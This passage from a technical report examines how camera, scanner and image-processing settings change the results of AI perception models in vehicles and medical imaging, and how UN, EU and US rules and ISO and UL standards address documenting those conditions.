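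The maker would need to add an acquisition annex to document the range of conditions in which it tested the detector. The annex could state an exposure of 0.1 to 2 milliseconds, a maximum amplification, a named version of the ISP settings, and a camera angle within 0.1 degrees of the calibrated value, which is an offset of about 9 centimetres at 50 metres.

Even if a carmaker omits such an annex because the camera is part of the vehicle's design, it still has to document the camera's exposure, calibration and ISP settings somewhere, though not necessarily in the ODD. Specifying a part number can keep the hardware the same on every car of a model, but it doesn't fix the exposure, which changes from frame to frame, the calibration, which can drift, or the ISP settings, which a supplier may revise.

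### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, where the government does not approve vehicles before sale.

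Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day. That would be at the end of January 2027, consistent with the date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote.

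The GTR, by contrast, binds a manufacturer only to the extent that its national government adopts it. WP.29 establishes the GTR by vote, and each member of the 1998 treaty is then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. A member that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. China already has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for level 3 and level 4 systems. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

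The UN rules require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to manage safety from design to retirement. The manufacturer must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring vehicles after sale. It must also write a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the required content as evidence that the driving system can safely perform the whole "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking and watching the road.

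UN News describes the required standard as driving at least as well as a competent human driver. Proposed guidance would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this comparison, including national differences (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer of a pedestrian detector would therefore have to choose and defend a figure such as the 0.93 accuracy in Hawkins and colleagues' example.

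This flexibility suits a quickly changing technology. A fixed test can become outdated, and developers can tune a car to pass it. But the approach demands a lot of the auditor. A safety case could include the full acquisition annex, and an auditor could demand evidence for the exposure range as part of the safety argument. A less experienced auditor might accept a result for "daylight" without asking how the camera produced the images.

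### At the edge of the ODD

The UN definition attaches an ODD to each feature, so the manufacturer has to describe the operating conditions for each one. It must also design what happens when those conditions no longer hold. Some features rely on a "fallback user", a person who takes over when the system requests it. Otherwise the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", roughly the UN counterpart of the EU's minimal risk condition. A British paper in the GlobalAutoRegs collection lists leaving the ODD, faults, collisions and a failed handover to the user among the reasons for entering this condition.

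Negotiators were still amending the fallback requirements shortly before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). They have continued to debate them since. In September Canada proposed describing the end of a fallback as "possible vehicle resting positions", such as stopped in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space, which differ greatly in risk. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group also want the car to stop by itself if the user is not properly engaged when the time for a handover runs out.

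All of this assumes that the car detects when it has reached the limits of its ODD. A rain sensor can detect a shower, but a camera drifting out of calibration doesn't change the weather or the road, so a check based only on the written ODD would let the feature keep running.

The UN working group plans a second phase of work on topics including the ODD description, the safety case and systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task. It must deliver its draft amendments by January 2029. A separate guidance document, which explains the requirements and suggests evidence for them, was due to go to WP.29 in November 2026, with adoption planned for March 2027. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

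Verification is another item for this second phase. A British review of Regulation No. 185 found that some requirements have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. A manufacturer could therefore document a limit without knowing what evidence an approval authority will accept for it.

### AI and suppliers under the UN rules

The UN rules address the behaviour of the vehicle and mostly leave the technology to the manufacturer. The draft GTR contained a statement on artificial intelligence, however. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) records that the trade bodies for carmakers and their suppliers sought to clarify it in December 2025. According to a related UN description of automotive AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, vehicles do not keep training their regulated safety systems on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the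 manufacturer must validate again before installing it. The description is not part of Regulation No. 185, but it fits a regime in which approval applies to a known version of the software.

More specific rules on AI are still at the proposal stage. In October 2026 Japan presented a plan for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model turns camera images into driving decisions. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The example requirement for the detector would also be harder to apply to such a model, which may not produce a separate pedestrian box whose position a tester could measure. The acquisition problem would remain, because the model still starts from camera images.

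The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system" that would cover a manufacturer's handling of data, model development, validation and changes. Auditors would examine the company's procedures, and regulators would not need AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. Such an audit could reveal whether a company tracks ISP versions in its training data, but not how well the detector works with a particular version, so it would complement product tests better than it would replace them.

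The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have examined whether a supplier's automated driving system could receive approval as a "separate technical unit", which a carmaker would then install in its vehicles. Auditors would not have to repeat the same assessment for every car model. The British paper lists drawbacks, including that the requirements are difficult to split, legal responsibility is unclear, and companies may withhold information from one another. All three would affect the pedestrian detector. A supplier could obtain approval with a camera behind one windscreen, and a carmaker could then mount it at a different angle behind another. The British paper suggests validating the system in vehicles, which should expose some of these differences.

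An older UN text, Regulation No. 157, goes into more detail on this link. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive within a lane on certain roads. Manufacturers must describe where they install the sensors, which materials surround them and which installation specifications are critical, such as angle tolerances. They must also list the inputs the system senses and the working range of each. These requirements cover much of the calibration line in the acquisition annex. They are less useful for the ISP, because a company could list "camera image" as an input without describing the processing that produced it.

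Many cars with a pedestrian detector are not automated in this sense, because the driver is always in charge. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers these driver-assistance systems. It calls the measurable limits within which the system can assist "system boundaries". A manufacturer could record camera conditions more naturally under this heading than under an ODD, because a system boundary need not be a feature of the road.

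### European type approval

In the EU, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out this process for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer defines the operational design domain (ODD) and its boundaries. The system must recognise whether the ODD's conditions hold, anticipate leaving the ODD and respond when a condition no longer applies. At the boundary, it must carry out a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition.

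The regulation is more concrete than J3016 about what the vehicle must recognise. Its list includes rain and snow, fog, time of day, light intensity, lane markings, road category and, where relevant, geographical area. Light intensity is the closest the list comes to covering camera settings. A vehicle could measure 2,000 lux correctly and switch on the feature while the camera used an untested exposure time.

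Until 2026, manufacturers could use this route only for small series of at most 1,500 EU registrations per vehicle type per year. The 2026 amendment lifted the cap for automated valet parking because the European Commission considered the technology ready for large-scale production. A weakness in a limit of use can therefore affect far more cars. The amendment also added tests in which the car meets crossing pedestrians, parked obstacles and other traffic. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can request additional scenarios from within the ODD, so one authority could test the same feature more strictly than another.

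Two of the amendment's provisions apply to the acquisition chain, though neither mentions camera settings. If the parking feature relies on information from outside the vehicle, the manufacturer must ensure that this information is available, compatible and secure while the feature operates. If a car park replaced its sensors, the information from the new ones would still have to meet this requirement. The manufacturer must also make arrangements with suppliers and service providers so that its safety management covers their work. These arrangements may include contracts, "clear interfaces" or a quality management system. The manufacturer could sensibly use a contract to make its camera supplier report every change in ISP settings, but the law leaves that choice to the manufacturer.

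The UN regulation can also become part of this system, because the EU incorporates regulations under the 1958 treaty either as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to its own legislation, according to a legislative proposal by the European Commission (2025). The EU AI Act's duties on training data do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI.

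### Self-certification in the United States

An American carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can start selling them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later test the vehicles, investigate defects and require a recall. No federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive or requires its maker to document an ODD. Some states add their own requirements. California, for example, has long required companies to identify the ODD when they apply for a permit to deploy driverless cars.

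At the federal level, documentation has been voluntary. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, quoted in a 2022 report by the French transport directorate DGITM, states that "Entities are encouraged to define and document the Operational Design Domain". It also encourages them to document how they assess, test and validate the system within that domain. DGITM notes that later international documents reused much of this wording, so the guidance has had more influence than its voluntary status would suggest.

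NHTSA is now updating this guidance. On 31 July 2026 the agency opened a docket for public comments on which topics the new guidance should cover. The comment period is due to close on 31 July 2027, though the agency may extend it. NHTSA intends to publish draft chapters one by one and then combine them. The proposed topics include safety cases, system capabilities, validation, remote assistance, data monitoring and maintenance.

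None of the proposed chapter titles mentions the ODD, sensors or AI. The ODD would fit into the chapter on capabilities, and camera calibration into the one on maintenance. If NHTSA splits the subject this way, linking the two chapters would help, because a repair shop can restore a camera to the condition in which it was tested only if someone has recorded that condition. A company could still decline to follow the guidance.

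NHTSA also plans a rulemaking on how to assess the performance of automated driving systems. Unlike the guidance, a final rule would bind manufacturers, but they would still certify their own compliance unless Congress changed the law. The United States regulates medical devices differently, since the FDA can ask the maker of a nodule detector about reconstruction kernels before the product goes on sale, while no federal official has to see a carmaker's camera exposure settings before its vehicles are sold.

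### Hazards without a fault

The voluntary standards give engineers more help in working out what the ODD requires of the camera. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, deals with faults, such as a broken camera or a software error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a fault.

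In the blurred pedestrian example, the car turns towards a crossing on a dull afternoon, the camera exposes each frame for 10 milliseconds as its designers intended, and the detector misses the pedestrian even though every component has met its specification. Under ISO 21448, the dull light and the turn are triggering conditions, and the detector's poor performance on blurred images is a functional insufficiency.

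A team that follows the standard looks for such combinations and estimates the risk. If the risk is too high, the team changes the design or restricts the use, for example by shortening the exposure, slowing the car before turns, or raising the minimum light level in the ODD. It then tests the known hazardous scenarios and looks for unknown ones, for instance by driving on public roads. The team also sets its own criteria for when the remaining risk is acceptable.

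This is close to the acquisition problem because it links a condition in the world to a weakness in the sensor or model. It works only if the team knows how the camera behaves, and Heyn and colleagues' interviewees reported that suppliers and carmakers often leave assumptions about this undocumented. Road testing might still reveal the problem, but only if the test cars happened to meet enough pedestrians while turning in dull light.

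### The model's data

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to address the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers an AI component from its safety requirements to its monitoring in use. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

Its data provisions treat a dataset much like any other safety-related part. Developers derive requirements for the dataset from the safety requirements for the model. They plan how to collect and label the data, analyse how errors or gaps in it could lead to unsafe behaviour, and check the finished dataset against the requirements. They also maintain it as conditions change. A company now has to explain why its images suit the model's task, however many it has collected.

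ISO/PAS 8800 also uses the model's input space, which is the range of inputs that the model could receive. For the camera problem, this is more useful than the ODD because it distinguishes between images that the ODD groups as one case, such as images of a pedestrian at noon taken with exposures of 0.2 and 2 milliseconds. A team that defines this space carefully would include exposure, ISP version and calibration error among its dimensions, and would check that the test set covers them in combination with the weather and the pedestrians.

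The specification doesn't require these dimensions for every product or set a minimum number of images for each. That is reasonable, because it has to cover cameras, radar and models that don't take images as input. But a company could describe its input space only in terms of weather and road users, and an assessor would need some knowledge of cameras to notice the omission.

### The safety case that asks about the sensors

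UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Its third edition appeared in 2023. The developer submits the safety case to independent assessment, but the standard doesn't require a particular design or test score. It provides long lists of topics, hazards and common mistakes as prompts. The developer must address the mandatory prompts and give a reason for leaving out certain others.

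Its prompts on sensing match the acquisition annex more closely than anything in the other texts. The developer has to argue that calibration, filtering and other processing of sensor data give acceptable sensor performance throughout the ODD. For the example car, this would mean showing that the detector receives usable images from 2,000 lux to full sun, with the exposure policy and ISP settings the car uses. The prompts on machine learning extend the argument to the training and test data. If the evidence covered only exposures of up to 2 milliseconds, an assessor could ask what prevents the camera from using a 10-millisecond exposure.

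For now, the most practical way for a carmaker to close the gap is probably to use UL 4600's prompts to write the safety case that Regulation No. 185 will require. ISO 21448 would help the carmaker find dangerous combinations of light and movement, and ISO/PAS 8800 would help it collect suitable images. No binding rule requires this approach, and the carmaker would still have to decide how much blur, noise or misalignment the detector can tolerate. The safety case goes mainly to assessors and authorities. A garage replacing the windscreen works from the repair manual, so the carmaker also has to state the permitted camera angle there.

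## How scanners, settings and image processing change a medical model's results

A hospital can run a nodule detector without knowing which reconstruction kernel the manufacturer tested it with, and the software will still return marks, diameters and nodule types. Whether those results are as good as advertised depends on how strongly the kernel and other settings affect the model. The cleanest way to measure this effect is to run the model on two images of the same patient that differ only in how a machine produced them.

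### What changes in a CT image

A CT image is a grid of numbers in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Healthy lung measures about −850 HU, and a solid nodule measures slightly above 0 HU. Dose, kernel and slice thickness each change these numbers differently.

The noise from a lower dose should hide small nodules first, because the detector has fewer pixels over which to average it out. With pixels 0.7 mm wide, a 10 mm nodule covers about 160 pixels in its central slice, and a 5 mm nodule covers about 40.

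The kernel mainly changes edges. Some nodules have a solid core at about 40 HU inside a hazy rim at about −600 HU. Suppose the software counts everything above −200 HU as core. A soft kernel that blurs the edge with a standard deviation of 0.8 mm moves the core's measured edge inwards by about 0.25 mm on each side. A sharper kernel with half the blur moves it half as far, so the same core measures about 0.25 mm wider on the sharp image than on the soft one.

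How much a thick slice dilutes a small nodule depends partly on where the nodule happens to lie. A 3 mm nodule that lies exactly within a 3 mm slice appears at full strength at its centre. If it straddles two slices, its centre appears in both at about −400 HU, halfway to healthy lung. According to *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026), the ratio of slice spacing to nodule diameter governs this effect. A hospital can choose closer slices but can't control where the nodule lies when the patient holds their breath. Hospitals also lose detail permanently when they store only thick slices. *Technical limitations and error propagation in the 3D printing pipeline* reports that a scanner may reconstruct slices of 0.5 to 0.6 mm while the exported files contain only 2 to 3 mm slices.

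Radiologists also miss small nodules in noisy images, but they can allow for many of these changes. They recognise grain, scroll through neighbouring slices and can ask for the other reconstruction. A model works directly from the pixel values, and if all its training images came from soft kernels, its training did not teach it to disregard the texture of a sharp one. A difference of 0.25 mm, about a third of a pixel, is too small to notice by eye, but it can change the medical advice when software compares a diameter with a fixed cut-off.

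### The same scan with two kernels

Soliman measured this effect on 155 nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study. Each scan had one version with the soft B30f kernel and one with the sharp B80f kernel. The detector was a RetinaNet network trained on LUNA16, a public set of chest scans. Switching the kernel changed the detector's diameter estimate by 0.27 mm on average, increasing it for some nodules and decreasing it for others.

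For 8 of the 155 nodules (5.2%), the change moved the diameter across 6 mm or 8 mm, which are cut-offs in the follow-up guidelines of the Fleischner Society, an association of chest specialists. Under these guidelines, a single solid nodule below 6 mm often needs no further scan, while one just above 6 mm usually leads to another scan within a year.

In a larger set of 367 nodules from 110 patients, Soliman counted a change of category only if the diameter shifted by more than 0.41 mm, the variation expected between repeat scans. Even so, 12% of the nodules between 6 and 10 mm changed category (95% confidence interval 6 to 19%), as did 5.9% of those between 3 and 6 mm. None of the nodules above 10 mm, which were all far from both cut-offs, changed category.

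The confidence score that the detector gave each mark did not differ significantly between the kernels (p = 0.22). This is weak evidence that the kernel doesn't affect detection, because Soliman excluded nodules that the detector found with only one kernel.

Soliman digitally degraded about 180 scans from another public collection, changing one property at a time to isolate the effect of each setting. Extra noise, which imitates a lower dose, reduced the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect its diameter measurements. A simulated kernel change altered the measurements but not the confidence. A maker that tests only detection or only measurement could therefore approve settings that impair the other.

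The kernel's effect also looked similar across manufacturers. Using 737 nodules scanned on GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba machines, Soliman trained a classifier to tell soft from sharp images by the detector's internal values. When trained on three manufacturers' images, the classifier worked almost as well on the fourth's (AUC 0.94 to 0.98) as classifiers trained and tested on a single manufacturer's images. Evidence from one manufacturer may therefore partly apply to another. But the test examined the detector's internal values, so it did not establish that diameters shift equally across manufacturers.

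Soliman tested only one detector, and most of the nodules were solid. Hazy nodules have fainter edges and may be more sensitive to changes in the image. The simulations are also not calibrated to real scanners. The simulated kernel changed measured diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real kernel did, but its effect on fine image texture was only about an eighth of the real kernel's. Lower confidence is a warning sign, but it doesn't mean the detector missed the nodule, and misses remained rare.

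### A commercial detector on its recommended scanner

Coreline Soft recommends Siemens SOMATOM scanners for its AVIEW detector. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (2025), Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues ran a version of AVIEW on 300 screening scans from one such scanner in Tianjin, China. The software classified each scan by whether it contained a "risk-dominant" nodule, the one with the largest solid part, which determines the patient's follow-up. Two radiologists had agreed that 111 of the scans contained one.

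AVIEW identified 86 of those 111 scans (77.5%) with a medium-soft kernel and 35 (31.5%) with a sharp one. It still marked 82.0% of the radiologists' nodules on the sharp images, compared with 87.4% on the medium-soft ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It failed at the next step, when it assigned each nodule a type. Among the nodules that both AVIEW and the radiologists considered the largest, the types matched in 50 of 57 cases with the medium-soft kernel and in 11 of 62 with the sharp one.

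In one published example, AVIEW misclassified a solid nodule as calcified on the sharp-kernel image. Calcified nodules are usually harmless, and the study's rules did not allow them to be risk-dominant, so the software could detect a nodule and then exclude it from consideration. AVIEW classifies nodules by measures of brightness and texture. A sharp kernel exaggerates edges and noise, which probably explains much of the error.

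The radiologists searched for nodules on medium-soft images, which may have favoured that kernel in the comparison. The difference is still too large to dismiss, and the researchers included Coreline Soft employees, who had little reason to exaggerate it. The result shows a weakness in AVIEW's recommendation, since a hospital could buy the right scanner and still choose a kernel that badly degrades the classification. Slice thickness mattered much less. Going from 1 mm to 2 mm slices reduced the rate only from 77.5% to 74.8%, although the researchers made the 2 mm slices from the 1 mm images in software.

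*Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* found a similar pattern in four commercial products, which detected nodules consistently across doses and reconstructions but classified their type poorly. Detection isn't always this stable, though. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence* cites a systematic review by Khan and colleagues that attributes AUC reductions of 10 to 20% to differences in kernel, dose and slice thickness. Soliman's detector and AVIEW's were both trained on LUNA16, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independently trained detectors.

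### What the file header leaves out

Soliman and Mao and colleagues knew which kernels they were comparing, but anyone who works with archived scans has to look the kernel up in the DICOM header, where each manufacturer uses its own codes. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of AI for lung screening, lists dozens of Siemens codes as smooth, along with six GE names and Toshiba's FC01. One of the GE names is STANDARD. Soliman's phantom images all had this label, even though they were reconstructed with different methods. Soliman's four pixel features distinguished these images more reliably as the iterative method's share of the image increased (AUC 0.91 at 30% and 0.99 at 70%).

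The DICOM header may also lack the relevant field. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that PadChest, a public chest X-ray dataset, identifies only the scanner's manufacturer, even though devices from one manufacturer can process images differently. DICOM also lets manufacturers store information in private fields whose meaning the standard does not regulate, according to *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*.

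The same study found errors in the field for body region, partly because staff sometimes select a preset protocol intended for another part of the body. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* checked 22,274 X-ray files for the direction from which the image was taken. The series description gave it in only 56.5% of them, and in 2.9% of those it would have labelled a side view as a front view. That error rate may be tolerable for sorting an archive, but a hospital that relies on the header to keep unsuitable images away from a model would let some through every day.

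### Microscope slides and retinal photographs

Pathology allows a cleaner experiment than CT, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide many times without harming anyone. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners. They tested 13 pathology foundation models, large networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for smaller models to use, and one network trained on ordinary photographs. For each network, they trained small classifiers on slides from a public American archive to predict properties such as tumour grade.

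The AUC was largely similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. Suppose a classifier gives a slide a probability of 0.55 on one scanner and 0.45 on another. If the other slides shift in the same way, their ranking and the AUC stay the same, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the patient gets a different result. Thiringer and colleagues measured how consistent the classifiers' decisions were across all five scanners, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model and task.

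Two of the scanners were separate units of the same Hamamatsu model, and their images gave almost identical results. This supports naming scanner models in a limit of use, although one foundation model, Virchow, separated even these two units' images slightly.

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, found a milder effect in soft-tissue tumours. They trained classifiers on images of the same slides from each of three scanners, then tested them all on images from one of the three. Accuracy stayed high with the foundation models TITAN and UNI-v2 whichever scanner had supplied the training images, but dropped noticeably with four other networks. One of those four was CONCH v1.5, which had been among the most consistent in Thiringer and colleagues' tests. A device maker therefore can't assume that a foundation model that was robust in one task will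 be robust in another.

Older systems could lose more accuracy when the scanner changed. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested a standard detector of dividing cells. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cells and false detections, averaged 0.683 when it was trained and tested on images from the same scanner, and 0.325 when it was trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from another.

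Developers can now reduce this sensitivity considerably. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained a small part of each of seven foundation models on matching images of the same tissue from different scanners and stains. The original models matched an image from one scanner to the same spot among 256 candidates from another scanner in 75 to 98% of cases, and the retrained models in over 99%. The test used scanner and stain combinations that were absent from training, but the same tissue locations. But on one breast cancer dataset, retraining raised one model's calibration error (the gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies) from 8.4 to 23.4 percentage points, even as its classification improved.

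The reported effects of changing retinal cameras are smaller still. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, photographed patients at an Indian eye hospital with both a portable and a desktop camera. A model for grading diabetic eye disease was 75.9% accurate on the portable camera's images and 77.8% on the desktop camera's, a difference well within the margin of error. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes another system as consistent across four cameras. Its sensitivity for more than mild disease was between 93% and 100% on all four, but its specificity was about 86% on two and 99 to 100% on the others. At 86%, it would wrongly flag about one healthy patient in seven. If each camera was used on different patients, some of this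 difference may not be due to the equipment.

### When a model recognises the hospital

The FDA warns in draft guidance that a model can learn to recognise a scanner instead of a disease when the two coincide in its training data, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861, without using any information about the lungs.

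A model trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on its own test set, which held new images from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because that set contained just 39 pneumonia cases. A further experiment supports this explanation. When Zech and colleagues selected patients so that pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital, the model's score improved on its own test set but not in Indiana.

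The model may have recognised more than the scanner, since hospitals also differ in their patients and in the markers they place on X-rays. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that if a hospital reserved one X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, the machine's traces would reveal the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

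Newer models still pick up traces of the scanner and institution. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier used the numbers that such models produce from chest X-rays to identify which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner, with 85.7% accuracy. It identified which of 37 institutions the X-ray came from with 46.6% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports at least 99% accuracy in identifying which of four scanners produced a blood-cell image, for all 11 models it tested.

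Such traces do harm only if a later step uses them. In the chest X-ray study, pairs of models agreed just as well across manufacturers as within one. But *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) warns that a search for similar CT scans can return patients who had the same kind of scanner instead of the same disease. A maker can reduce the risk by collecting images of sick and healthy patients in similar proportions from every machine, but only if it knows which machine produced each image.

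### When the upstream step is also a trained model

Many scanners now use a trained network to reconstruct an image or remove its noise. The network's output depends partly on what its training images looked like, whereas filtered back projection applies the same formula to every scan. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), written by FDA staff in their own names, stresses that AI can make an image look better but can't add information about the patient.

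One example is a brain MRI scan with an artificial lesion. MRI scanners can work faster by taking fewer measurements. When the scan was four times as fast, the lesion was visible with both conventional and AI reconstruction. At eight times the speed, the lesion disappeared from both images. The conventional image looked so poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, but the AI image looked good enough for a diagnosis.

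Delfino and colleagues also describe a CT study in which radiologists looked for liver metastases. The radiologists found 159 of 161 (98.8%) on standard-dose images made by filtered back projection, but only 136 (84.5%) on lower-dose images with AI reconstruction, even though they rated the AI-reconstructed images as better. Dose and reconstruction changed together, so the study doesn't separate their effects.

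AI reconstruction can also help a detector. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* tested nodule software on very-low-dose scans and found that the software detected more nodules after deep-learning reconstruction than after filtered back projection, though small nodules remained difficult. The network probably removed noise that was hiding nodules present in the measurements. It could not have recovered a nodule that was missing from them.

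When a trained network processes images before they reach a detector, the noise in an image becomes a less reliable sign of how much information it contains. In Soliman's simulations, the detector became less confident as noise increased, which is a useful warning. A denoising network can remove the noise without restoring a nodule it obscured, so the detector, or a pixel-based check on its inputs, may no longer react. The detector's maker also may not know what data the upstream network was trained on or the conditions under which it works reliably. The FDA clears many imaging products for general use on the basis of laboratory tests and sample images, and Delfino and colleagues note that makers generally provide no results for specific clinical tasks. A hospital can therefore combine two cleared products that nobody has tested together.

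Joseph and colleagues tried to remove the small difference between their two retinal cameras by using a network that converts photographs to a common style. When they trained the grading model only on converted images, its accuracy on the portable camera fell from 75.9% to 69.7%. Training it on a mixture of original and converted images raised accuracy to 79.2%, although the margins of error overlap with the original result. The converter was the same both times, so testing it separately could not have predicted whether it would help or harm the grading model.

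## How cameras, lidar and on-board processing change a vehicle model's results

A pathology laboratory can scan the same glass slide on five scanners, but researchers who study vehicle sensors cannot repeat a real traffic scene exactly to record it with another sensor. They instead reprocess recorded data, simulate the scene or compare recordings from different cars. Reprocessing is the best of these methods for isolating a single change, but it can only alter the data after the sensor has captured them.

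### Glare, dirt and gaps between laser beams

Shortening a camera's exposure reduces the blur of a pedestrian when the car turns, but it also lowers contrast relative to noise, which matters most when a low sun is in the picture. Suppose a person in a dark coat stands in front of a shaded wall. In 2 milliseconds, each pixel on the wall collects 400 electrons and each pixel on the coat 360. The random arrival of light adds noise of about 20 electrons, so the 40-electron difference between coat and wall is twice the noise. If the camera cuts the exposure to 0.2 milliseconds because of the sun, the difference falls to 4 electrons, but the noise falls only to about 6. If the camera keeps the longer exposure, the pixels around the sun fill up and turn white.

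Dirt on the glass sits too close to the lens to be in focus. If the lens opening is 3 mm wide, a 1 mm speck directly in front of it blocks about 11% of the light from the affected directions and leaves a faint, blurred patch. A splash of mud wider than the opening can hide part of the road completely. A thin film of grease scatters light from the sun or headlamps across the image and lowers the contrast everywhere.

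A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and each reflection gives a point in three dimensions. Its resolution depends on the angle between neighbouring beams. Beams separated by 1.3 degrees are 1.1 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres, so only one or two lines of points fall on a person 1.7 metres tall. Reducing the angle to 0.4 degrees puts four or five lines on the same person.

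Where a lidar is mounted determines what its beams can reach. Suppose a parked car 1.5 metres high is 10 metres away, and a person 1.7 metres tall stands 5 metres behind it. A lidar on a roof 2 metres above the road can reach the top 45 cm of the person, but one on a bumper at 0.6 metres can't reach any part of them.

### Image processing tuned for people

Engineers have often tuned image signal processors (ISPs) for human viewers, which can worsen a detector's results. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), errors accumulate from one processing step to the next, and some of the lost information would have helped detection. For example, a 12-bit sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary 8-bit image has 256 levels per colour, so an average of 16 raw levels are merged into one.

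*POS-ISP* (2026) describes an experiment that changes only the processing done by the camera's image signal processor (ISP). The researchers kept the detector frozen. It was YOLOv3, an older network trained on the everyday photographs of the COCO dataset, and they tested it on LOD, a dataset of real low-light images. ISPs tuned to reduce the detector's errors generally gave better detection than the camera's built-in ISP. One competing method, ReconfigISP, was hampered because it blended processing steps during training but had to select among them in use. Since the detector never changed, the built-in ISP's disadvantage came from the processing. The disadvantage could be a different size for a carmaker's own detector, which has probably trained on images from the ISP it will use.

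Other researchers train the ISP and the detector together. *FreqAdapt* cautions that learned ISPs are often too large for small on-board computers, but the one in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) has only about 3,000 parameters and processes a 3840 × 2160 image in under 27 milliseconds. That would be fast enough for a camera running at 30 frames per second if the car's computer were as fast as the test machine.

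A detector trained jointly with an image signal processor (ISP) learns to work with that particular ISP. This affects the detector's limits of use, because a supplier who later retunes the ISP for a nicer picture also changes the conditions under which the detector performs.

### Compression

Compression is easy to study because researchers can compress the same recording at many strengths. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (2026) reports such a test for remotely operated cars, which send their sensor data over a 5G network. The researchers measured mean average precision (mAP), a score that falls with both missed objects and false detections, averaged over classes such as cars and pedestrians. For a camera-only 3D detector, mAP dropped significantly as image compression increased. For a lidar-only detector, they merged points into increasingly large cubes called voxels,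 which lowered mAP noticeably more than image compression did.

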